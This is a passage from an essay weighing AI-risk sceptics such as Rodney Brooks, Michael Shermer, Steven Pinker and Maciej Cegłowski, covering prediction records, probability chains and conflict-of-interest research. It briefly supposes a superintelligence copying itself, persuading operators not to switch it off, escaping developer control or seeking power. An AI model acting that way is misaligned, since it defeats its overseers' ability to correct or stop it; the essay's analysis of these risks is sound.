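One reader objected that similar arguments could be used to dismiss global warming. Brooks answered that there had long been data for global warming, while there was "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. He added that people who took every imaginable danger seriously would be frozen by fear. But the evidence he was asking for would have to come from machines approaching that level, so his answer depends heavily on how well he judges their progress.

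### How his predictions have turned out

Brooks dated most of his 2018 predictions "no earlier than" a certain year and some "by" a certain year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he also gave early verdicts on seven dates between 2026 and 2028 because he thought the outcomes were already clear. The table counts the dates he had settled by mid-2026, excluding spaceflight, and relies on his own account of what happened.

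| Subject | Dates settled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, taxis and parking | 10 | 9 held, 1 disputed (driverless taxis) |
| Robots for homes, care and delivery | 4 | 4 held |
| New kinds of AI software | 4 | 3 held, 1 missed (a conversational agent in use in 2025) |
| What academics, journalists and investors say about AI | 5 | At least 2 held; the others are too loosely worded to score firmly |

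His record on physical machines is very good. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and using the toilet. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he reported that a few laboratories had demonstrated single tasks but that no general solution was in sight. He also predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to find its way around almost any American home. By his account none had, and the robots that navigated best indoors still could not get up or down a single step.

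Others who worked on self-driving cars did much worse. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he says none of them had come true. The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) praised him for fighting hype "one successful prediction at a time".

But all 14 of Brooks's dates for cars and robots are "no earlier than" dates, so a prediction counts as correct even if the machine never arrives. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction holds, though he calls it "wildly optimistic". Two of his deadlines for spaceflight were too early. He expected a second American company to put people into orbit by 2022, but this happened in 2024, and he expected weekly tourist flights to the edge of space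 by 2026, but they will not begin by then. He has been very good at recognising that other people's dates were too early, which is easier than predicting when a machine will arrive.

Driverless taxis came sooner than he expected. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. That month he also added a category to his scorecard, "hemming and hawing", with Waymo as the main example. It covers things that seem to have happened although the underlying achievement is not what everyone expected.

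He has a case, because Waymo's cars ask remote staff for help when they are unsure what to do. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much they rely on this help. The cars asked for confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks also complains that the cars rarely drop him right at his house. But his 2018 prediction did not mention remote help, and passengers do ride with nobody at the wheel, so an independent judge might well have marked him wrong.

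Brooks grades his own predictions, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023) he calls the yearly review a "self appraisal". He is sometimes strict with himself. He had predicted that fewer than 50 large US cities would have driverless taxis before 2028, and in 2026 he decided to count services that use remote operators, which made the prediction easier to refute. But in the same post he says both of his early verdicts on spaceflight were correct, then explains that the weekly tourist flights will miss his deadline. He leaves the original wording of every prediction in place, so readers can judge the results themselves.

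### What he foresaw about software

The record is much less informative about software, because five of the nine dated predictions concern what people would be saying about AI. Brooks predicted, for example, that by 2020 the popular press would run stories that the era of deep learning was over. A handful of articles would make that prediction true, even though deep learning was far from over. The language models that followed are very large deep-learning systems.

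Brooks's most accurate prediction was the date of the "next big thing" in AI. He said in 2018 that it would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and language models dominated the field in 2023. A June 2017 paper had introduced the transformer, the design behind them. In 2026, Brooks asked himself whether he had seen language models coming and answered "No and yes". He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the new thing would be. Even in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He had also predicted something "beyond deep learning", but language models are a form of deep learning.

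After 42 years in the field, Brooks had a good sense of how often it changes direction, but not of where it would go next. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, which include prompt feedback. He had received such feedback for decades from robots that got stuck or dropped things, but had nothing comparable for language models.

He also expected a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context to be in use in 2025. In January 2026 he judged that he had been too optimistic, because language models still lacked a proper memory of past events. Many users would disagree, since ChatGPT has been able to save facts about them and use them in later conversations since 2024. But Brooks wants a system that follows the flow of human life, which takes more than saved notes. As with Waymo, whether his prediction came true depends on how strictly he interprets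 it.

Brooks knows the danger of predicting outside his subject. At the end of 2017 he nearly forecast that the price of Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but he left the prediction out because he had no expertise in cryptocurrency. In 2026 he called that a wise decision. He counts all of AI as his subject, and he has worked in it for fifty years. But knowing why robot hands are clumsy doesn't help much in judging what a language model will be able to do after another round of training.

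He thinks language models produce something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is accurate. The first time he used ChatGPT for programming, it gave him detailed instructions that relied on Apple functions that did not exist. He expects companies to compete over how to constrain these models, and he thinks some uses will be dangerous without such constraints. The danger he describes comes from unreliable products, and he does not discuss systems that are good at pursuing the wrong goal.

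Leading experts can miss what comes next in their own field. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in 1942. Szilard had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs, but he needed his training as a physicist to work out how a chain reaction might be possible. Experts are also not usually wrong when they dismiss something. Brooks thought Hyperloop, a scheme to send passengers through tubes at very high speed, never made technical sense, and the companies that tried to build it have closed.

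### Does slow deployment matter if software copies for free?

Brooks's experience is most valuable when he writes about deployment, the long process of getting an invention into general use. In 2017, he described new factories whose control systems still imitated the electrical relays of the 1960s. One major manufacturer of these systems told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. He therefore thought it a "nutty fantasy" that an AI system could take over the world's factories to make paper clips, because people would be dealing with physical wiring for decades.

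Robots are expensive to make and slow to replace, while another copy of a program costs almost nothing. Brooks acknowledged this difference in the same essay, but he argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use. Bell Labs began developing the operating system Unix in 1969, and commercial versions appeared about 15 years later. A free version, Linux, followed in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Adoption can be slow even when copying is easy, because some organisations wait to see how a new program works out for others and some do not want to change how they work. He thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape a whole economy.

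This is a serious answer to people who expect AI to replace most office workers within a few years. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of regular users within three years of its release, but Brooks could fairly reply that using a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one.

A catastrophe, however, might not require wide adoption. A criminal who wants to use an AI model to break into computers needs only one copy and does not have to persuade a cautious manager to install it. A system could escape its developers' control in their laboratory, before it had any customers. If an AI system needed robot bodies or automated factories to cause great harm, it would have to wait for them, and Brooks is an excellent guide to how long that might take. He is a much less useful guide to what it could do through computer networks or by persuading people to act for it.

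### What Brooks has at stake

Brooks's businesses make robots, not language models, so he has no obvious financial reason to defend the companies that build the most capable AI systems. But he has usually had robots to sell, and customers' fear of intelligent machines is bad for that business. He published his reassuring 2014 essay on the website of a company whose main product, Baxter, worked next to people in factories. Motherboard called the essay's case excellent, but described Baxter as a robot "whose only function is putting people out of work". MIT CSAIL's *Former CSAIL director's fear* (2014) reports that in the same period he was warning that the world might not have enough robots.

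Brooks has a more direct interest in the argument over humanoid robots. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (February 2026) that Brooks had called Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks's own company, Robust.AI, makes Carter, a wheeled warehouse robot that workers can steer by a handlebar. Investors who put billions into humanoids have less to spend on machines like his. When Brooks criticised Waymo's dependence on remote staff, he added that his company's robots need no remote operators and "just work". Robust.AI also reprints his forecasts on its website, as *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*.

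Still, his criticism of humanoids looks sound. He began building them at MIT in 1992, and Rethink sold thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies. He has published a slide from 1998 in which he made much the same sales pitch as today's humanoid companies. His objections are also specific enough to check. He says, for example, that the robots cannot get up after a fall, that their batteries last minutes, and that a hidden operator controls their hands whenever they handle objects at live demonstrations. In January 2026 he quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article from the month before, in which several makers of humanoids admitted that the technology was overhyped. Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to Apple's failed Newton handheld computer. These people have the opposite financial interest to Brooks, yet they agree with him about the state of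 the technology.

Brooks also has a reputation to protect. He has been telling people to calm down about AI since at least 2014 and has promised to keep reviewing his predictions until he is 95, so it would be embarrassing to change his mind. He seems to know that age and eminence can mislead. In his 2017 essay he quotes Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is impossible is very probably wrong, and adds that he should probably be wary of this himself.

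### Roboticists who disagree with him

Hans Moravec had much the same experience as Brooks but reached almost the opposite conclusion. In the late 1970s both were at Stanford, where Moravec built a cart that used a camera to find its way and took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. He spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2003 co-founded Seegrid, which makes self-driving vehicles for warehouses. He knew how hard simple tasks are for robots. Roboticists still use the name "Moravec's paradox" for the observation that a computer can more easily match an adult at board games than a one-year-old at seeing and moving around.

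Yet in *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years and would go on to surpass people. He estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with computer-vision programs that did a similar job, then projected when computers would be powerful and cheap enough to match it. He thought of the machines as humanity's descendants and was content for them to take over.

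Moravec and Brooks differ mainly over what holds AI back. Moravec thought intelligence would follow once computers were powerful enough, while Brooks thinks each new ability has to wait for new ideas, which may take decades. Language models offer some support to both views, because they required a new idea, the transformer, and far more computing power than earlier systems. Robots still lack the abilities of a small child, as Brooks expected. Both men built robots and started companies that sell machines to warehouses, so neither their experience nor their business interests can explain why they disagree.

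A more recent example is Anca Dragan, who did research at the University of California, Berkeley, on how robots can work with people, and then became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 she and her colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which treats severe harm to humanity as a risk that developers should prepare for. She works for a company that sells AI, so she is not independent. But some of her Berkeley research was about robots that pursue the goal their designer wrote down instead of the one the designer meant. That problem is much closer to the paper-clip story than the problems of grip, balance and battery life that Brooks has worked on.

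## How good are the arguments of sceptics from outside the field?

Brooks complained that the people who feared AI did not work in the field. Several of the best-known sceptics of AI risk don't work in it either. Michael Shermer trained as a historian of science and publishes Skeptic magazine. Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who studies language. Maciej Cegłowski is a web developer who runs a bookmarking site and writes the blog Idle Words. None of them knows from experience how AI systems behave, so their opinions alone are weak evidence, but their arguments may still be good.

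### Michael Shermer

Shermer made his case in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a March 2017 column in Scientific American. He wrote that every doomsday scenario depends on a long sequence of events, and that the disaster won't happen if any one of them fails to occur. He also argued that AI was developing slowly enough to leave time for safeguards, that a machine would need emotions before it could want anything, and that no apocalyptic prediction had ever come true.

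Anyone can check the claim about past predictions. In a longer article for Skeptic, Shermer listed warnings about nuclear war, overpopulation, pandemics, asteroid strikes, nanotechnology and much else. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a similar list and concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses "is much greater than the supply". That is a good reason to be wary of fashionable predictions of doom. But predictions of human extinction were bound to have a success rate of zero, because a correct one would leave nobody to record it. Some dangers on Shermer's list, such as nuclear war, also still exist. The record is short, too. The Palladium essay found hardly any popular fear of technological doom even in the late nineteenth century, when the closest thing was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. The essay accepts that people should judge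 the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the general pattern.

Shermer expected AI to improve gradually, partly because cars do. In an answer for the website Edge, he wrote that he had just replaced his 2010 Ford Flex with the 2014 model, which looked almost identical from outside but had dozens of small improvements. Language models changed far more than that in the four years from 2019 to 2023. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one, which GPT-4 could do.

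Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, pointed out another difference between AI and cars. AI systems can help to design better AI systems, so progress might speed up sharply. Torres admitted that nobody knew how likely this was.

Shermer's claim about emotions is his weakest. He took it from the science writer Michael Chorost, who argued that an AI without feelings could not want to do anything, let alone harm people. Torres answered that a bulldozer needs no feelings to wreck a city once someone has jammed its throttle open, and borrowed a second example, the heat-seeking missile, from the existential-risk scholar Olle Häggström. These examples show that a machine can do great damage without emotions, but not that it would resist people who tried to stop it, since a runaway bulldozer does nothing to prevent people from shutting it off.

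By July 2024 Shermer had become a little more specific about the dangers he accepted. In *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, published in Skeptic, he gave seven reasons to doubt that AI threatens human existence, most of them familiar from 2017. ("Protopia" is the writer Kevin Kelly's word for slow, steady improvement.) But he also recommended a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation worried about extinction. The paper's list of risks includes terrorists using AI to create pathogens and people losing control of AI systems.

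He has since interviewed people on both sides. In Skeptic's *Are We Building a God?*, an episode of his podcast, he spoke to the author Robert Wright, who thinks AI is advancing faster than most people realise. In November 2026 he interviewed Pinker for an episode called *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. Judging by the title, he has not changed his mind about extinction.

### How unlikely is a long chain of conditions?

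Shermer's best-known argument came from a practitioner. Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering who works on robots, wrote in 2014 that AI would be a serious problem if five things happened: people built a machine as intelligent as a human, it came to understand how it worked, it then improved itself into a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), it began consuming resources by accident or out of malice, and people failed to pull the plug. He judged the risk "improbable" but not impossible.

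Neither man put numbers on the steps, and the result depends on them. The chance that a whole chain happens is the chance of each step multiplied together:

| Chance of each step | Chain of five steps | Chain of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

A ten-step disaster has a probability of about one in three if each step is 90% likely given the earlier ones, and about one in a thousand if each is 50% likely. Choosing between 50% and 90% for a step such as "people build a machine as intelligent as a human" takes knowledge of machine learning, chips and investment as well as logic.

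The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. Someone could split "people build a machine as intelligent as a human" into finding the money, making the chips, generating the electricity and having the right ideas. Splitting a step does not make it less likely, so each smaller step needs a higher probability than the original. Someone who gives 50% to every step that sounds uncertain can make almost any future look very unlikely by splitting it into enough steps.

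The steps may also be linked, in which case you have to estimate each one's probability assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose someone puts the chance of a dangerous superintelligence at 50% and, thinking of ordinary computers, puts the chance that people would fail to switch it off at 5%. Multiplying these gives 2.5%. But a superintelligence might copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators not to switch it off. If people would fail to stop such a machine half the time, the answer is 25%. Computer security specialists can help estimate that failure rate better than a historian of science, who has little to go on.

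Even skilled forecasters can make an event look less likely than it is by breaking it into a list of hurdles. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination for president, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at a total of about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. The hurdles were linked, because winning early primaries makes later ones easier to win. This one miss doesn't discredit the method.

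Winfield's chain also describes only one route to disaster. If there are five independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Yampolskiy stresses this point, writing that there is an infinite number of pathways to a dangerous AI. He considers deliberate design the hardest to dismiss, since nobody could prevent a person from building a dangerous system on purpose. That route doesn't require an accident, although the person would still have to build something very capable.

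However, even an infinite number of routes can have a small total probability. If the most likely route has a 0.1% chance and each of the others is half as likely as the one before it, the chance that at least one happens is no more than 0.2%. The total also depends on how much the routes overlap. Five routes with a 5% chance each have a combined chance of 25% if no two can happen together, but only 5% if they would all happen together, for instance because they all depend on the same breakthrough.

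Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply more simply that the chain argument is incorrect because AI already does harm and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. But Shermer was arguing about the end of civilisation, and the harm AI does today is weak evidence of how likely that is.

A better reply is to study particular routes to extinction in detail. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who specialises in the security risks of new technologies, did this with his colleagues for nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they could not rule out extinction, but found that each route required human action and that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles. Such a study draws mostly on knowledge of physics, biology and climate science, which machine-learning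 engineers don't have.

Shermer's reassurance itself depends on a chain of conditions. He quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who suggested that people would notice a machine becoming dangerous and turn it off. That requires the warning signs to appear, the people who see them to understand them, their employers to act in time and the off switch to work. If many companies build powerful systems, all this has to go right every time a system becomes dangerous.

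### Steven Pinker

Pinker thinks people who fear AI misunderstand intelligence. In his Popular Science essay *We're told to fear robots*, he wrote that they treat it as a wish-granting potion that animals have a little of, humans have more of and machines could have in unlimited amounts. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can only learn about the world by observation and experiment. He also argues that being clever is different from wanting something, and that people who expect intelligent machines to seize power are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto them.

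Pinker, a psychologist, has expertise in human ambition, and safety researchers agree with him that intelligence and goals are separate. That is why they worry that a very clever machine could have a harmful or pointless goal. But Pinker, like LeCun, sees no reason for a machine to seek power unless someone gives it that desire, while safety researchers think almost any goal would give it a reason. Research on why evolution made people competitive cannot settle this disagreement, because the safety researchers' argument does not depend on the machine being competitive.

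In his open letter, Alexander disputes the claim about intelligence by arguing that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the exact meaning of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He also mentions a joke paper arguing that machines can never be larger than people, because size has many dimensions. A tall person may be thinner than a short one, yet everyone can see that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

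This is a strong reply, especially since Pinker's doubts have a poor record. Alexander quotes him doubting in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would get much better. In 2023 Pinker noted that they could not infer that someone alive in the morning and evening had been alive in the afternoon, and wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

But high test scores do not rebut Pinker's point about observation and experiment. Torres calculated that a human brain simulated on a fast computer could earn a PhD in under five minutes. A PhD in biology takes years partly because cells take time to grow, and thinking faster would not speed up their growth. A cleverer scientist might need fewer experiments, but people who do experiments are the ones to judge how many fewer. Neither Pinker nor Alexander, a psychiatrist, has any special authority on that question.

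In his most quoted argument, from the 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker called the fear of AI self-refuting. He said it assumes that people are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that the machine is clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. To the second point, safety researchers reply, as they do to Brooks on paper clips, that the machine might understand what people meant and carry on regardless.

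Whether people would be so careless is a question about companies and accidents more than about computing, and Pinker has changed his mind about it. He wrote to Alexander in September 2026 to explain why he thought the danger of extinction was exaggerated. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly AI companies would release their products. His admission about the companies weakens his argument, which relied on people being too sensible to hand over control before testing the machine.

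He still rejects the extinction scenarios. In remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who believe in them pile "one dubious assumption after another". Shermer makes the same argument about a chain of assumptions, and both versions lack numbers. The standfirst of Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) says that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and clear legal responsibility. In November he discussed the difference between AI safety and AI doom at greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

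Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 20% and wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. The two men disagree more about the probability than about whether AI companies need outside control.

### Maciej Cegłowski

Cegłowski gave his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) at a web conference in Zagreb in October 2016. It opens with the question of whether the atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, which American physicists asked before they tested the bomb in 1945. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release a great deal of energy. Cegłowski calls the concern legitimate. The physicists calculated that the burning air would lose heat faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction could not keep itself going.

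They could do this because they knew the relevant physics. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a self-improving AI, which is a problem for anyone who is sure that it would or wouldn't be disastrous.

Toohey summarises the rest of the talk in *Maciej Cegłowski argues AI doomsday fears resemble a religion, not science*. Like Pinker, Cegłowski denies that intelligence is a single quantity that someone could simply increase. He also doubts that greater intelligence brings control over others. His example is Stephen Hawking, who was far cleverer than any cat but could not have persuaded an unwilling one to get into its carrier.

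The example of Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier makes a fair point about the limits of intelligence without the physical means to act. But human intelligence also produced the carriers that people use to take cats to the vet every day. An AI could also use language to influence people, which Hawking could not do with a cat.

Much of Cegłowski's talk is about the people who believe in AI risk. He compares their ideas to a religion and calls AI risk "string theory for programmers", meaning that it is fun to think about (quoted in Nielsen's *Superintelligence*, 2022). Boing Boing (2016) praised him for explaining how an idea without evidence had taken hold of so many brilliant people, including Hawking. A sociologist might learn something from the comparison with religion, but it is a poor guide to whether the belief is true, because people can believe something true for bad reasons.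 Cegłowski also says that enough people take the scenario seriously "that we have to take them seriously" (quoted in Roblog's *Superintelligence*, 2021), and he goes on to dispute its premises.

Cegłowski was more far-sighted about data. He said that the most effective way to get interesting behaviour out of AI was to pour data into it, so companies would want to collect as much as possible, for example by putting microphones in people's homes. Developers did later train language models on enormous amounts of other people's writing. His point is a reason to worry about surveillance as well, but it doesn't suggest that superintelligence is impossible. He does not appear to have revised the talk, though the systems it describes are now ten years old.

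### Which premises need technical knowledge?

The table shows what a person would need to know to judge the sceptics' main premises.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of doom have always failed | Shermer | History; logic, to see what a record of survival can prove |
| AI will improve slowly enough for people to react | Shermer | Machine learning; economics |
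| A machine must have feelings to pursue a goal | Shermer | Philosophy; some idea of how programs work |
| Machines will not seek power unless someone gives them the desire | Pinker | Machine learning and safety research; psychology only for the comparison with people |
| People would test a powerful AI before trusting it | Pinker | History of accidents and of business; what tests can detect |
| Intelligence is not a single quantity | Pinker, Cegłowski | Psychology for people; test results for AI |
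| Belief in AI doom resembles a religion | Cegłowski | Sociology; history of religion |

Outsiders can assess the history and sociology well. But the probability of a catastrophe depends much more on how fast AI improves, whether it would seek power and whether tests would reveal this, and judging these questions requires technical knowledge.

On such questions the sceptics often rely on practitioners. Shermer quotes Winfield, Schmidt and Andrew Ng, who was a vice-president of the Chinese technology company Baidu when he compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Pinker wrote in Popular Science that most AI experts were not losing sleep. It is reasonable to ask people who know more, but Google and Baidu were both investing heavily in AI, so an outsider who takes a premise from their executives loses some independence.

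### Hawking, Rees and Bostrom

The most famous warnings about AI also came from people who did not build it. Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that it could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, while slow biological evolution would keep people from catching up. It is uncontroversial that evolution is slow, but the claim that machines could redesign themselves is a technical one, and Hawking's work on black holes gave him no special insight into it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that people nevertheless treated his prophecies with "guru-like gravitas".

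Like the sceptics, Hawking had help from a practitioner. One of his co-authors on a 2014 newspaper article about the danger of advanced AI was Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The article's technical claims deserve attention because Russell signed it, and Hawking's signature adds very little.

The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. His estimate covered many dangers, including engineered viruses and nuclear war. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth because craters record past impacts. AI has no comparable record, and Rees knows no more than Pinker about what such a record would show.

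Nick Bostrom is harder to classify. He is a philosopher who has not made his career in building AI, so he lacks field expertise. But he has studied how AI might cause a catastrophe since at least 2003, when he described the paper-clip machine, and he now has as much safety expertise as almost anyone. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he said he wrote his 2014 book *Superintelligence* partly to draw attention to the risk and partly to make enough progress on it that others could find specific research projects to pursue.

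Bostrom's paper-clip story is a logical argument that needs no laboratory experience. It shows that a machine could destroy people without hating them, but not that anyone is likely to build such a machine. On that question, Bostrom depends on technical evidence as much as Shermer does. Bostrom's view, repeated by Torres, that doom is the "default outcome" of superintelligence needs the same support as Winfield's view that it is improbable.

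A reader who ignores Pinker on the speed of AI progress because he is a psychologist also has to ignore Hawking on it because he was a physicist. This objection doesn't apply to Shermer's point about failed prophecies or Bostrom's about harm without malice, because neither depends on knowing how AI works.

### Would you ask a lawyer about cancer?

Yampolskiy would go further and discount untrained commentators on either side, much as people ignore a lawyer's opinion about cancer. His examples are "professional atheists", web developers and psychologists, which fit Shermer, Cegłowski and Pinker respectively.

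But people have good reason to trust oncologists, whose advice rests on tested results as well as training. Researchers have given competing cancer treatments to thousands of patients and compared how long the patients lived. An oncologist who recommends a drug can point to those results, and other oncologists will mostly agree about what they show. AI risk has no such body of results. Vermeer says that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", because they all involve crucial assumptions that nobody can test. Yampolskiy concedes in his own paper that nobody can test whether superintelligent systems are safe, because they do not exist yet.

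Training in AI safety gives people some advantage in judging these risks. Researchers have run many experiments on existing models, and an outsider who contradicts the results without having read them deserves little attention. Safety researchers have also spent years looking for flaws in each other's arguments. But their advantage over a careful outsider shrinks as predictions move further from systems that anyone has tested.

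Outsiders can be useful even in cancer research. In 2006 scientists at Duke University claimed they could tell from a tumour's genes which chemotherapy would work. Two statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to reproduce the results and found elementary mistakes, including lists of genes that had shifted by one row. Duke eventually stopped the clinical trials that relied on the work. They needed the data and a great deal of time to find these mistakes, but no experience of treating patients. A philosopher who spots a bad inference in an argument about AI is doing similar work, unlike a celebrity who declares the whole subject nonsense.

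### What these sceptics have at stake

None of the three sceptics makes a living from AI, so they are free of the most obvious conflict of interest, but they do have audiences. Shermer's magazine, *Skeptic*, publishes sceptical articles, and his podcast, *The Michael Shermer Show*, has run to more than 590 episodes. The magazine's subscribers probably enjoy seeing popular fears debunked, and some might leave if he endorsed one.

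However, he has disappointed them before. In 2006 he wrote in Scientific American that he had doubted man-made global warming but the evidence had convinced him it was real. Skeptic has also published an article on the opposite side of the AI debate, which argues that machines will probably become much better than people at solving problems and that keeping their goals in line with human ones will be difficult.

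Cegłowski was known as a critic of Silicon Valley, and a talk mocking its billionaires for fearing AI fit that reputation well. He seems to have had little else to gain from it.

Pinker has more to defend. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now* argue that violence has declined and life has improved over the centuries, and that people who expect disaster are usually wrong. An AI catastrophe would make that optimism look badly misplaced, though it would not make the books' historical data false. He has also publicly dismissed the danger from AI since at least 2015. To his credit, he admitted two mistakes in a letter defending his position, when he could easily have left them out.

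## Which way do professional interests push judgements of AI risk?

Shermer's financial stake in his magazine and Pinker's in his books are small compared with a stake in an AI company. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly hoping for more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Many of the people who know these companies' systems best own some of their stock, so they might be expected to play down the danger. Some of them nevertheless say publicly that AI might kill everyone, which leads other people to suspect them of exaggerating the danger.

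### Four ways an interest can shape opinion

Selection can make a profession look calmer even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about its work, and 20 of those 40 resign. The worried share falls from 40% to 25%. It would also fall if worried students stopped applying for jobs there.

Motivated reasoning means judging arguments for an unwelcome conclusion more harshly than arguments for a welcome one. A researcher who does this ends up sincerely believing what suits her. A silent researcher, by contrast, has reached the unwelcome conclusion but keeps it to herself, perhaps because a contract forbids her to speak or because she fears losing friends or a promotion.

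Funding can steer research without changing anyone's opinions. If companies pay for a hundred studies of how to make a model more useful and one study of how it might escape control, the published record will be lopsided even if every study is honest.

Observers can sometimes tell these mechanisms apart. Someone whose contract limits what she can say will have something new to say when it lapses, while someone who has talked herself into a belief will probably keep repeating it after she retires.

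### Evidence from medicine, law and accounting

The most thorough measurements come from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covers 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. At that rate, if half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

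Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment, so sloppy methods do not explain the difference. But a sponsor can choose a weak competitor to test its drug against, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and found that 90% of the company-funded ones favoured the funder's own drug.

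Reviewers cannot assign sponsors to studies at random, so part of the gap might exist because companies pay for trials of more promising drugs. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) describe several experiments that did assign interests at random. Participants read 27 pages of material from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. Each participant played one side and tried to negotiate a settlement, but first guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for a good guess. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more than those playing the driver.

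In a later version, some participants learned which side they were on only after they had read the file. Their guesses differed by about $7,000 and only 6% of pairs failed to settle, compared with about $18,500 and 28% when people knew their side from the start. Knowing their side beforehand had affected how people took in the evidence. An engineer at an AI company is like the people who knew their side from the start, because she reads most of the arguments about AI risk after taking the job.

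Telling participants about the bias did not help, because they expected to find it only in their opponents. But asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the share of negotiations that failed from 35% to 4%.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, tested whether people with a conflict of interest believe their own biased statements. Participants valued a fictional company while acting as auditor for either its buyer or its seller. Sellers' auditors reported higher values than buyers' auditors, and they also gave higher values in private, when they were paid for matching the estimate of impartial experts. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, put the gap in private estimates at about 30%. They also tested 139 professional auditors, who were about 30% more likely to approve a company's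 accounts when they imagined being hired by the company rather than by an outside investor.

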